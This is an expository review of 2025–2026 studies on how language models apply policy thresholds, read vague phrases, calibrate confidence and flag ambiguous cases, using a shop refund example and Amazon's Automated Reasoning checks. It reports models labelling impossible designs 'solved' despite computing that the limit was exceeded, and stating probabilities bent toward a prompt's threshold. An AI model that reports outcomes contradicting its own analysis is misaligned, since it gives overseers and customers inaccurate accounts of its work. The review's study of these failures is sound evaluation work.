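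In the first experiment, people made mistakes in about 3% to 4% of answers for "most", "many" and "more than half", and in 6% to 9% for "few" and "fewer than half". A policy worded with "few" may therefore produce more mistakes, even in clear cases.

### Exact comparisons near the boundary

Some language models make most of their mistakes near the boundary when they compare exact quantities. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart, but their accuracy fell sharply as the quantities got closer, most clearly when the larger was less than about 1.6 times the smaller. For a 30-day limit, that range would cover 19 to 47 days.

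A rough weighing of two cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, fitted the models' answers better than conversion to a common unit did. The cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger number but a metre is the larger unit. They also conflict for "five weeks" and "30 days", although the researchers tested only lengths and masses.

Larger models can have a similar weakness. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two numbers correctly 94% of the time when only one was in scientific notation. It made some errors at every distance between the numbers, but it made the most when they were close. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes.

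A model's estimate can also fall at the threshold because the prompt mentions it. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers how likely a proposed code change was to fail its tests. One prompt treated wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting a change as equally bad. Another treated a wrong approval as ten times as bad and told the reviewer to reject any change with at least a 9.1% chance of failing. The evidence was the same in both prompts, so the estimates should have been too, but they differed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average.

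Much of that was ordinary variation, because estimates also changed between repeated runs of the same prompt. The additional movement was 2 to 7 points and was clear for three of the four reviewers. When a second model had raised no warning, Mistral Medium 3.5 gave the stated threshold as its own estimate in 37 of 80 cases. It never did so in the 80 matching cases where the prompt omitted that number.

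The researchers then had code apply the 9.1% rule to the estimates from the equal-cost prompt. Losses fell for all four reviewers, but only to about the level of rejecting every change. Kudum and colleagues didn't test vague phrases, but a shop could similarly have the model interpret "about a month" before giving it the 30-day limit.

### Failures far beyond a known limit

If errors came mainly from cases being close to the threshold, a model that can calculate a limit precisely should correctly judge cases far beyond it. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 12 models and 4,860 calls. Each problem gave either the load on a steel beam or the speed of a turbine disk. Yang and Wang used two independent methods to calculate when the beam would collapse or the disk would burst, then set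 the load or speed a known percentage above or below that limit.

In the main experiment, the models had to calculate several quantities and label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve". Beyond the limit, at least one of the quantities doesn't exist, so the models should answer "cannot solve". In separate questions, the models had to find only the limit.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, including some only 0.01% beyond the limit, and none of the 70 possible ones. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most two of 20 impossible beams, and accepted some 10% to 30% beyond the point of collapse. Yet these models had median errors of no more than 0.014% when the researchers asked them for the limits alone.

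The table shows how many impossible designs seven of the models rejected in the main set.

| Model | Beams, up to 1% over | Beams, 3–30% over | Disks, up to 1% over | Disks, 3–6% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| Fable 5.1 | 4 of 8 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8 of 8 | 11 of 12 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 8 |
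| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 8 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| Opus 5 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 12 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 |

Closeness to the limit explains some of these failures. On a finer set of beams, Fable 5.1 accepted all six that were 0.03% over the limit and rejected all six that were 0.1% over, as if it allowed a small tolerance. But the 12 models together rejected 68% of the designs that were up to 1% over and 72% of those that were at least 3% over, counting calls without an answer as failures to reject. Knowing which model answered would help predict a mistake far more than knowing the distance from the limit.

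Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 74 impossible designs in the main set without rejecting them. In 27 of those replies, all from the two Opus models, the model stated that the load or speed exceeded the limit, or gave a limit below it, but still used the label "solved". These replies placed the limit correctly relative to the load or speed and then gave the wrong label. Another 29 replies gave answers that fit a changed problem, such as one with a stronger beam.

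The researchers then created new designs and asked the models only whether the stated load or speed was possible. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs it received and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20, and neither rejected a possible one. When asked for full answers on the same designs, Opus 5 accepted 20 or 21 of the 40 impossible ones, depending on the format.

Other remedies were less reliable. On the original beams, a clearer instruction about when to decline raised Opus 5's rejections from three to ten out of 20. A separate label for each quantity raised them to 14, but did not consistently help on new designs. Letting Opus 5 run Python code made no detectable difference, even though the code printed a limit below the stated load or speed in 22 of the 28 replies that accepted an impossible design.

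A shop's model may therefore calculate correctly that a purchase is 45 days old and still write "refund approved". The shop could ask separately whether the purchase is within the limit. Leaving the final decision to a solver or ordinary code, as PolicyGuard does for contracts, would be safer still.

The loads and speeds were exact numbers, so the experiment tests the comparison and the refusal, not how models read vague words. The original problems were still ambiguous in two ways. They didn't specify whether the figures were rounded, and if they were, every beam 3% or less over the limit could have been possible. They also didn't specify which of two beam sections determined the strength where they met. When Yang and Wang clarified both points, Opus 5 still rejected only five of 20 impossible beams, compared with none in a parallel run of the original text. The new designs in the feasibility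 test included both clarifications.

Complicated rules can also cause errors unrelated to how close a case is to the threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong answer in seven of 68 cases about an invented spacecraft law. The researchers repeated each of the seven ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times. Most of these failures had disappeared by April, although the model's name hadn't changed. The researchers' company sells a competing rule engine.

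### The missing test with vague phrases

A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that varies how far a vague phrase is from a policy threshold. The nearest work tests each side of a rule or compares clear cases with doubtful ones. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generates test conversations for customer-service agents and counts separately whether they cover each side of a condition, such as a limit on changes to a booking. The tests caught all eight faults planted in an airline agent's policy, but only four of eight in a shop agent's.

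In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged whether content was safe under a strict policy and then under a looser one. Moving the threshold reversed 34% to 78% of their verdicts on ambiguous items and 30% to 68% on supposedly clear ones. Each model changed its verdict more often on ambiguous items, by 3 to 20 percentage points.

A direct test could keep the message "I bought these about a month ago" and vary the return window from 15 to 60 days. Known purchase dates from customers who used the phrase would show how often their returns were late under each window. If the model's only problem were its reading of "about a month", its errors should become rare as the window moved away from 30 days. If it still granted refunds under a 15-day window, a better reading of the phrase wouldn't help, and the shop would need to fix how the model compares the purchase date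 with the window or how it refuses refunds.

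## Whether models can tell which cases are doubtful

A shop that refers doubtful returns to an employee needs its model to identify those returns. It could have the model give a confidence score for each return and refer every case below, say, 90%. This works only if the model's confidence is lower in the cases people find doubtful, and a model can pass the usual test of confidence even when it isn't.

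### Three meanings of calibration

A model is well calibrated when its stated numbers match observed frequencies. Researchers use the word for three comparisons, each of which needs different data:

- **Calibration to accuracy** compares confidence with how often the model is right. If it is 80% confident about each of 100 purchase dates, receipts should show that about 80 are correct. This needs questions with known answers.
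- **Calibration to people** compares the model's spread of readings with people's. If 60 of 100 people would call a pair of boots "unused", the model should give that reading 60%. This needs many people's judgments of the same case.
- **Calibration to outcomes** compares crossing probabilities with how often the threshold was in fact crossed. Of 100 purchases with a crossing probability of 0.45, about 45 should turn out to be more than 30 days old. This needs past messages together with the true dates.

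No record can show whether boots worn once on a carpet are "unused", so until the shop defines the word, it can only compare the model's judgment with people's. When a customer says "about a month ago", there is a true date. People's usual reading of the phrase can't replace that date, because customers who have missed the return deadline may use the phrase more often than others do.

Suppose ten people judge ten pairs of returned boots, and the majority verdict counts as the right answer. They are unanimous on five pairs and split six to four on the other five. A model gives every verdict with 80% confidence and matches the majority on eight pairs, missing two of the split ones. Its confidence equals its accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated to accuracy. But its confidence doesn't match the share of people who agree with each verdict. That share is 100% on the unanimous pairs, 60% on the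 three split pairs where the model sided with the majority, and 40% on the two where it sided with the minority. The model is therefore off by 20 points on eight pairs and 40 points on two. Its confidence is also the same for every pair, so the shop can't use it to choose which boots an employee should check.

A model that reported people's votes exactly would instead look underconfident by the usual measure. It would always pick the majority verdict and so be right every time, but its average confidence would be only 80%.

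Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed this with about 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from the other. A hypothetical model that knew all the votes had a calibration error of 0.25, where 0 is perfect, while a real model, RoBERTa, had an error of 0.14. Rescaling RoBERTa's confidence, a common remedy, cut its calibration error to 0.03, but its average distance from people's votes only fell from 0.26 to 0.22.

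A model's confidence can also match its accuracy when its crossing probabilities are wrong. Suppose it gives each of 100 purchases a 70% chance of being late, and 60 are late. It gives each of another 100 a 30% chance, and 20 are late. If it always predicts the more likely outcome, it gets 60 right in the first group and 80 in the second, so its accuracy is 70%, the same as its confidence. Yet it overstates the chance of lateness by ten points in both groups, and a shop that relied on it would refuse or refer too many customers who were on time.

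### What confidence reveals about doubt

On hard questions, models' confidence can be far from their accuracy. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a very difficult exam with heavy penalties for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, but its calibration error was 0.50. The other models' calibration errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85.

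*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares how four models and a group of people distributed emotion labels over the same texts. The distance between the models' distributions and people's, which is 0 when they are identical, grew as people disagreed more. For GPT-5.4 mini, it rose from 0.45 where people fully agreed to 0.65 where they fully disagreed. The models therefore matched people worst on the texts people disagreed about, which are the ones that most need a reviewer.

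*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between a single image classifier's uncertainty and people's disagreement. Most of the images that people found ambiguous still passed a minimum-confidence cutoff. Language models may behave differently, but a shop that got similar results from such a cutoff would decide most of its doubtful cases automatically.

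Training may be part of the cause. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out that models usually learn from majority labels. A comment that three of five people call offensive gets the same label as one that all five do, so the model learns to give both the same confidence. The researchers instead rewarded a model for stating a confidence close to the share of people who chose each label. This brought its confidence closer to people's votes without hurting its performance on the task. But most of their texts had only three to six annotators. With five, the majority's share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, so a company that wanted finer distinctions would need more people per case.

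### Texts that divide both people and models

Disagreement among several models may be a better sign of doubt than the confidence of one. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using yes-or-no questions from 14 political-science studies, such as whether a passage presents climate change as a security threat. For each study, the three researchers and 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the same 100 texts using the same written instructions. The researchers did not discuss difficult texts with each other.

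The measure of disagreement among the models is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share that answered yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. With 13 models, one dissenter gives 0.14 and two give 0.26.

| Studies | Models' disagreement where people agreed | Models' disagreement where people split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with more agreement among people | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven with less agreement among people | 0.085 | 0.239 |

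The models disagreed about three times as much on the texts that split the researchers as on the texts they agreed on. This is strong evidence that the same texts are hard for both, but disagreement among the models doesn't identify every doubtful text. The researchers split on 395 of the 1,400 texts, and the models' average disagreement on those was about what two dissenting models would produce. The models must therefore have been nearly unanimous on many of them.

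Model disagreement also predicted disagreement among specialists. Two experts on the subject of one study and three on the subject of another each labelled the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. Pairs of experts gave the same label 93% of the time on the high-agreement texts and 60% of the time on the low-agreement texts, which is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

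Some of the disputed texts are recognisably borderline. In one, a speaker from the Maldives describes climate change as a threat to the country's existence without mentioning security. In others, members of parliament thank and praise colleagues, which may or may not count as emotive language. Pairs of researchers agreed on that question only 53% of the time.

Clearer instructions removed much of the disagreement in one study. After Nakamura and colleagues rewrote them with explicit rules for what to include, what to exclude and how to treat mixed cases, agreement among the researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models reached a similar level of agreement with the researchers, but two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

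A company with only one model might ask it the same question several times to see whether its answer changes. The researchers tested this by running seven open models ten times on each text. Only three changed their answers significantly more often on texts that divided people. The largest difference was for gpt-oss-20b, which changed its answer at least once on 41% of those texts and 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B did so on 2% and 1%, so it would usually give ten identical answers to a doubtful question. Consistency can mislead in other ways too. For example, explanations made each model's readings of probability words more consistent but moved different models' readings further apart.

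Only three people judged the texts. They may happen to agree on a text that would divide a larger group, so some of the "agreed" texts are probably doubtful as well. The three had no training for the task, and GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped draft the instructions. Checks with the original instructions from three further studies gave similar results, although some weaker models didn't show the pattern.

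### When the policy changes the estimate

A stated probability can't reliably identify doubtful cases if it depends on what the company plans to do with it. In the code-review experiment by Kudum and colleagues, weighting a wrong approval ten times as heavily and stating the matching 9.1% threshold moved reviewers' estimates for the same code by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Mistral Medium 3.5 estimated exactly 9.1% in 37 of 80 cases when the prompt contained that number, and in none of the 80 controls.

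When the researchers changed the threshold to 4.8%, Mistral gave the new number as its estimate in 18 of 40 cases. Whenever its estimate equalled the threshold, it rejected the code, as the prompt required. Mistral may have copied the threshold, made an estimate biased towards it, or decided to reject the code first and then given a probability to match. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

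Because every code change had already passed or failed its tests, Kudum and colleagues could compare the estimates with the test results. Stating the stricter policy made the estimates less accurate on average. It also led the four reviewers to decisions with losses of between 1.4 and 3.7 units per pair of changes, whereas rejecting everything would have meant a loss of 1 unit per pair.

GPT-5.5's decisions had the highest loss, even though its estimates were the most accurate of the four models' when the prompt mentioned no policy. 97% of its decisions matched what the threshold required for the probability it had just given. Most of the loss came from the probabilities themselves, which were lower on average under the strict policy, so the model let through more faulty code.

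Some information in a prompt should change the estimate. The stated share of faulty changes, for example, is evidence about the code, unlike the seriousness of a mistake. When the researchers lowered that share from 50% to 10%, all four reviewers lowered their estimates, by 9 to 24 points.

Wang and colleagues found a different problem when they tested models on exam questions. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer earned nothing. Answering is worthwhile only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), or 91% for a penalty of 10. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' average confidence hardly changed, and they kept answering almost every question. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's decisions to answer or decline were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

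The stable averages are consistent with the code-review result, because increases and decreases in individual estimates can cancel out. In one of Kudum and colleagues' comparisons, Grok 4.3's average estimate changed by only 0.1 points under the strict policy, though in the main test its estimates for individual code changes moved by 13.6 points. A company checking whether its policy affects a model's estimates therefore has to compare them case by case.

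Models make some use of their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, in four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after controlling for a separate measure of its certainty. But a model can decline more often when it is unsure and still ignore the exact threshold.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% should have made them decline more, but the share fell by 0.8 points. So if a shop adds "refer the case if you are unsure" to its prompt and referrals rise, this doesn't show that the model is comparing its doubt with the shop's threshold.

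Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct. A model told 70% should give the answer under a 50% rule and decline under a 90% rule. The models scored 0.04 on average, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Qwen3 14B, a somewhat larger model, scored 0.46, but its decisions about its own answers hardly changed with the threshold.

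It therefore helps to separate the estimate from the decision, because the policy can distort the estimate and a model with a good estimate may not apply the policy to it. A shop could ask the model in one call for the probability of each purchase age, without mentioning the 30-day limit or the costs of mistakes. Code could then add up the probabilities of the ages past the limit and apply the review band. If the rule itself is vague, the model still needs its wording and purpose, but not the cost of a wrong refund. For example, "unused" may mean something different for boots and for batteries.

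Code can also combine separate pieces of evidence. Kudum and colleagues gave reviewers a warning with a stated reliability. Such a warning should multiply the odds of failure by a fixed amount. If a change has a 50% chance of failing, a warning that is right 80% of the time should raise that chance to 80%. In 11 of 12 comparisons, doing this calculation in code gave more accurate probabilities than asking the reviewer to revise its own estimate.

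Separate calls may not be essential. Kudum and colleagues suggest that a single prompt could work if the model had to commit to a probability before seeing the costs. The company should test either design by changing the policy while keeping the evidence fixed. The estimates should move no more than they do between repeated calls.

Applying the threshold in code doesn't make up for a poor confidence estimate. When Wang and colleagues did this on the hardest exam, all ten models scored better, but still below the zero they would have earned by declining every question. Moon got better results by first using known answers to convert each model's confidence into a probability. At a 50% threshold, code then answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, while the models with the "I abstain" line answered only 7%. But when Moon based the conversion on one trivia collection and applied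 it to another with a 75% threshold, the result was worse than never answering. A shop should therefore base the conversion on its own returns rather than someone else's data.

### Deciding which rules need judgment

A company may also want a model to read its policy and separate the rules that code can check from those that need judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can do this. For example, a firm may have to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. If the model leaves that decision to code, the firm may certify disclosures that nobody has assessed, whereas sending the dates to a judge only wastes money.

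Four models, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, labelled 832 conditions as checkable or not. Different instructions and rewordings brought the total to about 22,000 labels. On clear cases, chance-corrected agreement between pairs of models was nearly perfect, at 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. At least one model disagreed on 61% of these conditions.

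Rhodes then reworded the conditions without changing their meaning, by placing them in neutral templates or having another model paraphrase them. The table shows how often each model contradicted its own label, for conditions the models had disagreed on and for those they had all agreed on.

| Model | Templates, disputed | Templates, agreed | Paraphrases, disputed | Paraphrases, agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
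| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% |

Opus was clearly less stable on disputed conditions with both templates and paraphrases. GPT-4o was clearly less stable on them only with templates, and Sonnet only with paraphrases. Llama showed no clear difference with either method.

When Rhodes added a decision procedure, rules for borderline conditions and eight worked examples to the instructions, the share of conditions the models disagreed on fell from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA. But on the 71 conditions where the models agreed only after these additions, their shared label was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% where they had already agreed.

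The 71 conditions were harder to begin with, so the gap doesn't mean that the instructions made the models worse. Under the original instructions, the majority label on those conditions had been right 49.3% of the time. But labelling all 71 "checkable" would have been right 74.6% of the time. In 29 of the 30 errors, the models sent a checkable condition to a judge, which is wasteful but seldom dangerous. Replacing the eight examples with eight equally correct ones changed which conditions the models came to agree on, and the new agreement was right 75.9% of the time. A company could therefore get quite different results from two sets of sensible examples.

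These accuracy figures depend on an answer key that a language model largely produced. The model labelled the regulatory conditions from their text, without seeing the four models' answers. If its labels tended to match their initial answers, mistakes included, their unprompted agreement would look more accurate than it was. Rhodes replies that this would require a labelling model that calls too many conditions checkable. But by Rhodes's measure, Sonnet and Llama both tend to do this on regulatory text, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

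The low agreement between models doesn't depend on the answer key. Agreement was also low on 53 FINRA rules that one person had sorted, ranging from 0.34 to 0.48. All four models tended to call too few of those rules checkable, whereas on the smaller conditions some had tended to call too many checkable and others too few.

### Ambiguity or error

Nakamura and colleagues attribute disagreement among models mostly to real ambiguity in the texts and instructions. Rhodes, from similar observations, calls the disagreement "a bug, not humility". Rhodes argues that if the conditions were truly ambiguous, models would hedge, would not lean consistently in one direction, and would each give the same labels after rewording.

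None of these arguments is decisive. The models couldn't hedge because the instructions forbade it. Their leanings may reflect different cutoffs on a shared scale, much as two people can agree on the order of a group by height but disagree about who is tall. Llama called 145 of the 231 regulatory conditions checkable, and GPT-4o called 41, all but two of which were among Llama's 145. Unstable answers are also to be expected near a vague boundary, where a small change in wording can change the answer. In the annotation study, six of seven open models were more sensitive to prompt changes on texts that people disagreed about, which Nakamura and colleagues took as a sign of ambiguity.

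Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the errors. On regulatory text, GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four models, wrongly labeling only 1% of the conditions that need judgment as checkable by code. On the rules for an AI agent that handles credit, it mislabeled 71% of them, more than any other model. That figure rests on only 24 conditions, but all four models made this error more often on the agent's rules than on regulatory text. One rule forbids the agent from recording a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. Code can read the data field that the rule names, customer_consent_logged, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the check would only confirm the agent's own account. Labeling this rule checkable is therefore a mistake rather than a reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule.

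The two studies also differ in that Nakamura and colleagues asked whether a description fits a particular text, while Rhodes asked what kind of rule a condition is. A model could classify every rule correctly and still fail to identify the doubtful returns. For example, "unused" generally requires judgment, but boots in a sealed box are an easy case. A return can also be doubtful under a checkable rule such as "within 30 days" if the customer writes "about a month ago."

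The findings on clearer instructions conflict less when we consider who writes the policy. If a shop writes its own, defining "unused" more precisely changes what the right answer is, so more agreement among models is a real improvement. A bank can't redefine a regulator's words, and detailed instructions may lead its models to agree on a reading that the regulator would reject.

Rhodes also concedes that some conditions have no definite type, and adds that a single model's confident label means nothing in those cases. On either view, a company has reason to look again when models disagree. Agreement is less informative, since 83% of the credit agent's conditions that all four models called checkable were checkable, compared with 67% of all its rules. This is a risk for any system that treats agreement among models' translations as a sign that a case is clear.

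A company can find out whether a disagreement between models reflects ambiguity or error by having several employees separately judge the disputed cases, along with a sample of cases on which the models agreed. If the employees also disagree about a case, it is probably ambiguous. If they agree with each other but not with a model, that model is probably wrong.

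## Flagging interpretations that change the outcome

The shop would gain little from a model if several employees had to judge every return. It needs software that flags the returns where another plausible reading of the customer's words would reverse the decision. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which test a chatbot's answers against a company's rules, find some of these cases by comparing several translations of the same text.

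### How Automated Reasoning checks compare translations

An, Bayless and colleagues describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Suppose a customer writes, "I bought these boots about a month ago, can I return them?" and the chatbot answers yes. The tool then takes these steps:

1. Three language models separately translate the exchange into the policy's variables. Each translation has premises, such as daysSincePurchase = 30, and a claim, such as eligibleForRefund = true.
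2. A solver compares the translations by their logical meaning, so differences in how the models write the same condition don't matter.
3. Each distinct translation gets a confidence score, which is the share of the models that support it. If two models record 30 days and one records 35, the scores are 2/3 and 1/3.
4. The tool compares each score with a level of agreement that the company sets. By default, all three models must agree. If a translation falls short, the tool returns "translation ambiguous".
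5. If the models agree, the solver tests the claim against the policy. The claim is valid if it follows from the rules, invalid if it contradicts them, and satisfiable if it could be true or false. If the premises themselves contradict the rules, the result is "impossible".

According to AWS, an ambiguous result includes up to two competing translations and up to two scenarios that show how they differ. For the boots, the translations would be 30 and 35 days, and a purchase 35 days ago would fit only the second. The company can then improve its variable descriptions or ask the customer what they meant. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example "Can they take leave?", where it's unclear who "they" are.

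A satisfiable result means a missing fact could decide the outcome. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says no. Entry costs $35.75 with the senior discount, a processing fee and tax. But a visitor who buys 15 park credits for $9 pays only $35.34 in total, despite getting a smaller discount. The solver returned one scenario with credits and one without. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

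### The price of requiring agreement

An and colleagues tested the tool on 563 answers to questions about policy documents. Of these, 377 were correct, and the researchers had made most of the other 186 wrong by altering the conditions in them. Running each answer three times gave 1,689 decisions, 1,131 of them about correct answers. Nobody had corrected the software's formalizations of the documents.

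The researchers report two main measures, soundness and recall. Soundness is 1 minus the share of all decisions in which the tool approves a wrong answer. Recall is the share of correct answers that the tool approves.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
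| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging directly, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% |

Requiring all three translations to agree, instead of using just one, prevented 17 wrong approvals but made the tool withhold 148 more correct answers, almost nine for each wrong approval prevented. Most of the low recall has other causes, since the tool withheld 814 correct answers even with one translation.

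Soundness can make a cautious tool look better than it is, because a tool that approved nothing would score 100%. When all three models had to agree, 10 of the 179 approvals were wrong, or 5.6%, compared with 7.8% with one translation and 7.3% with Sonnet judging directly. The researchers prefer soundness because companies with thousands of conversations a day want to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval, but a customer who has just received an approval would care more about the percentage of approvals that are wrong.

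An and colleagues argue that withholding a correct answer isn't a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the case to an employee. This seems right for a bank whose chatbot might promise someone a loan at 0% interest, but a shop that loses 40 on a mistaken refund may prefer a method that approves three times as many correct answers.

After researchers spent several hours correcting the formalized rules for Ryanair's refund policy by hand, recall rose from 25% to 45.5% and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 cases, and the researchers had used some of them while making the corrections.

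### Ambiguity that a better answer can't remove

The researchers also had a language model revise rejected answers using the tool's feedback. On policies from six businesses, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Within five rounds, the model fixed 83.3% of the invalid answers and 68.8% of the satisfiable ones, but only 24.6% of the ambiguous ones.

Changing the formalized policy worked better for the ambiguous answers. The policy might lack a variable that the answer needed, or contain two variables with overlapping meanings, so that the models chose different ones. An ambiguous result can therefore come from a badly built policy as well as from a vague customer. If it is unclear when the customer bought the boots, improving the answer or the policy will not supply the date.

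Other ambiguities need a decision from the company. Ryanair's policy allows refunds for passengers whose flight is "delayed by at least 5 hours", but doesn't specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. A solver can show that the two readings give different results, but the airline has to choose between them.

### Formalizing a rule several times

A company can look for such problems before any customer arrives. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalize each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, using a setting that made its output more varied. For each pair of versions, a solver looked for a situation that only one of them allowed.

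One requirement is that the temperature of the dialysis fluid must be "within 33 to 40°C". In the researchers' illustration, one version of this requirement excludes both 33°C and 40°C, another includes both, and a third includes only 40°C. The solver finds that the versions disagree at these two temperatures, and the model adds the word "inclusive" to the requirement.

The method flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. After the model rewrote those 12, all five formalizations of each one agreed. But a rewrite can produce agreement by changing what a rule requires. One requirement originally called for a pump to deliver a drug at "the set rate or set volume". The new version requires "exactly the set rate" and omits volume. Hall and Eiers have the user review the final text, but acknowledge that they didn't directly measure whether the formalizations match the original intent.

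### Translating a rule back into English

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested another check. A model formalizes a rule, translates the result back into English, and formalizes that English without seeing the original. The rule passes if a solver finds that the two formal versions are equivalent.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. At first, 45% to 67% of the rules passed. For each failure, the model identified the first step that had changed the meaning and repaired it. After up to three repairs, 79% to 86% passed. When Claude diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

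Passing is useful but limited evidence that a formalization is right. One of the researchers, without knowing which formalizations had passed, judged that 13 of the 14 that passed captured the rule's meaning, as did 8 of the 11 that failed. Many failures may therefore be false alarms.

The check also can't detect an error that both formal versions share. If the first version drops a condition, the English translation won't contain it, and the second version will probably omit it too. The rules that no repair method could fix included some whose threshold depends on another fact, such as a shop's limit of 30 days for sale items and 60 for everything else.

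The same weakness would affect a customer's message. A model could turn "about a month ago" into 30, translate that back as "30 days ago", and turn that into 30 again. The two formal versions would match, even though the first step dropped "about".

Comparing the English translation with the original text would give a model a chance to notice the missing word. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) combined such a comparison with simple automatic checks in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. Their system turned 714 sentences about who may use which data into formal rules. It sent 75 sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 whose rules were wrong.

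Three of the five errors it missed were rules that had lost a condition but otherwise stayed close to the original wording, which is similar to dropping "about" from a date. Adding a judge from another model family reduced the missed errors only from five to four.

### When every model assumes the same number

Suppose all three models in Amazon's tool turn "about a month ago" into 30 days. Because the models agree and the refund follows from the rule, the tool reports a valid answer with a confidence of 1. It flags nothing, although the customer may have bought the boots 35 days ago.

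Adding models may not help if they all share the convention that a month has 30 days. Clearer variable descriptions could even hide the problem. If a description defines a month as 30 days, models that would have disagreed will give the same number, but the shop will know no more about the purchase date.

A range test avoids this by changing the number and comparing outcomes. With the 10-day margin from the earlier example, "about a month" covers 20 to 40 days. The program runs the return rule at 20 days and at 40, keeping all other facts the same. The rule grants the refund at 20 days and refuses it at 40, so the program flags the case. If both runs had given the same outcome, the program could have used it without knowing the exact date.

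The next table compares the two methods, using invented values and a 30-day limit.

| Customer's words | Days recorded by three models | Do the models disagree? | Plausible range | Does the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "about a month ago" | 30, 30, 30 | No | 20–40 days | Yes |
| "about a year ago" | 365, 365, 360 | Yes | 300–430 days | No |
| "about three weeks ago" | 21, 21, 21 | No | 11–31 days | Yes |

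Amazon's tool would flag only "about a year ago", where the disagreement doesn't change the outcome. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) gives a similar example of harmless disagreement. A language model wrote several programs to compare how many people are related to Genghis Khan and to Julius Caesar. One program assumed at least a million for Genghis Khan and at most 500,000 for Caesar, while another used 16 and 1, but both put Genghis Khan ahead.

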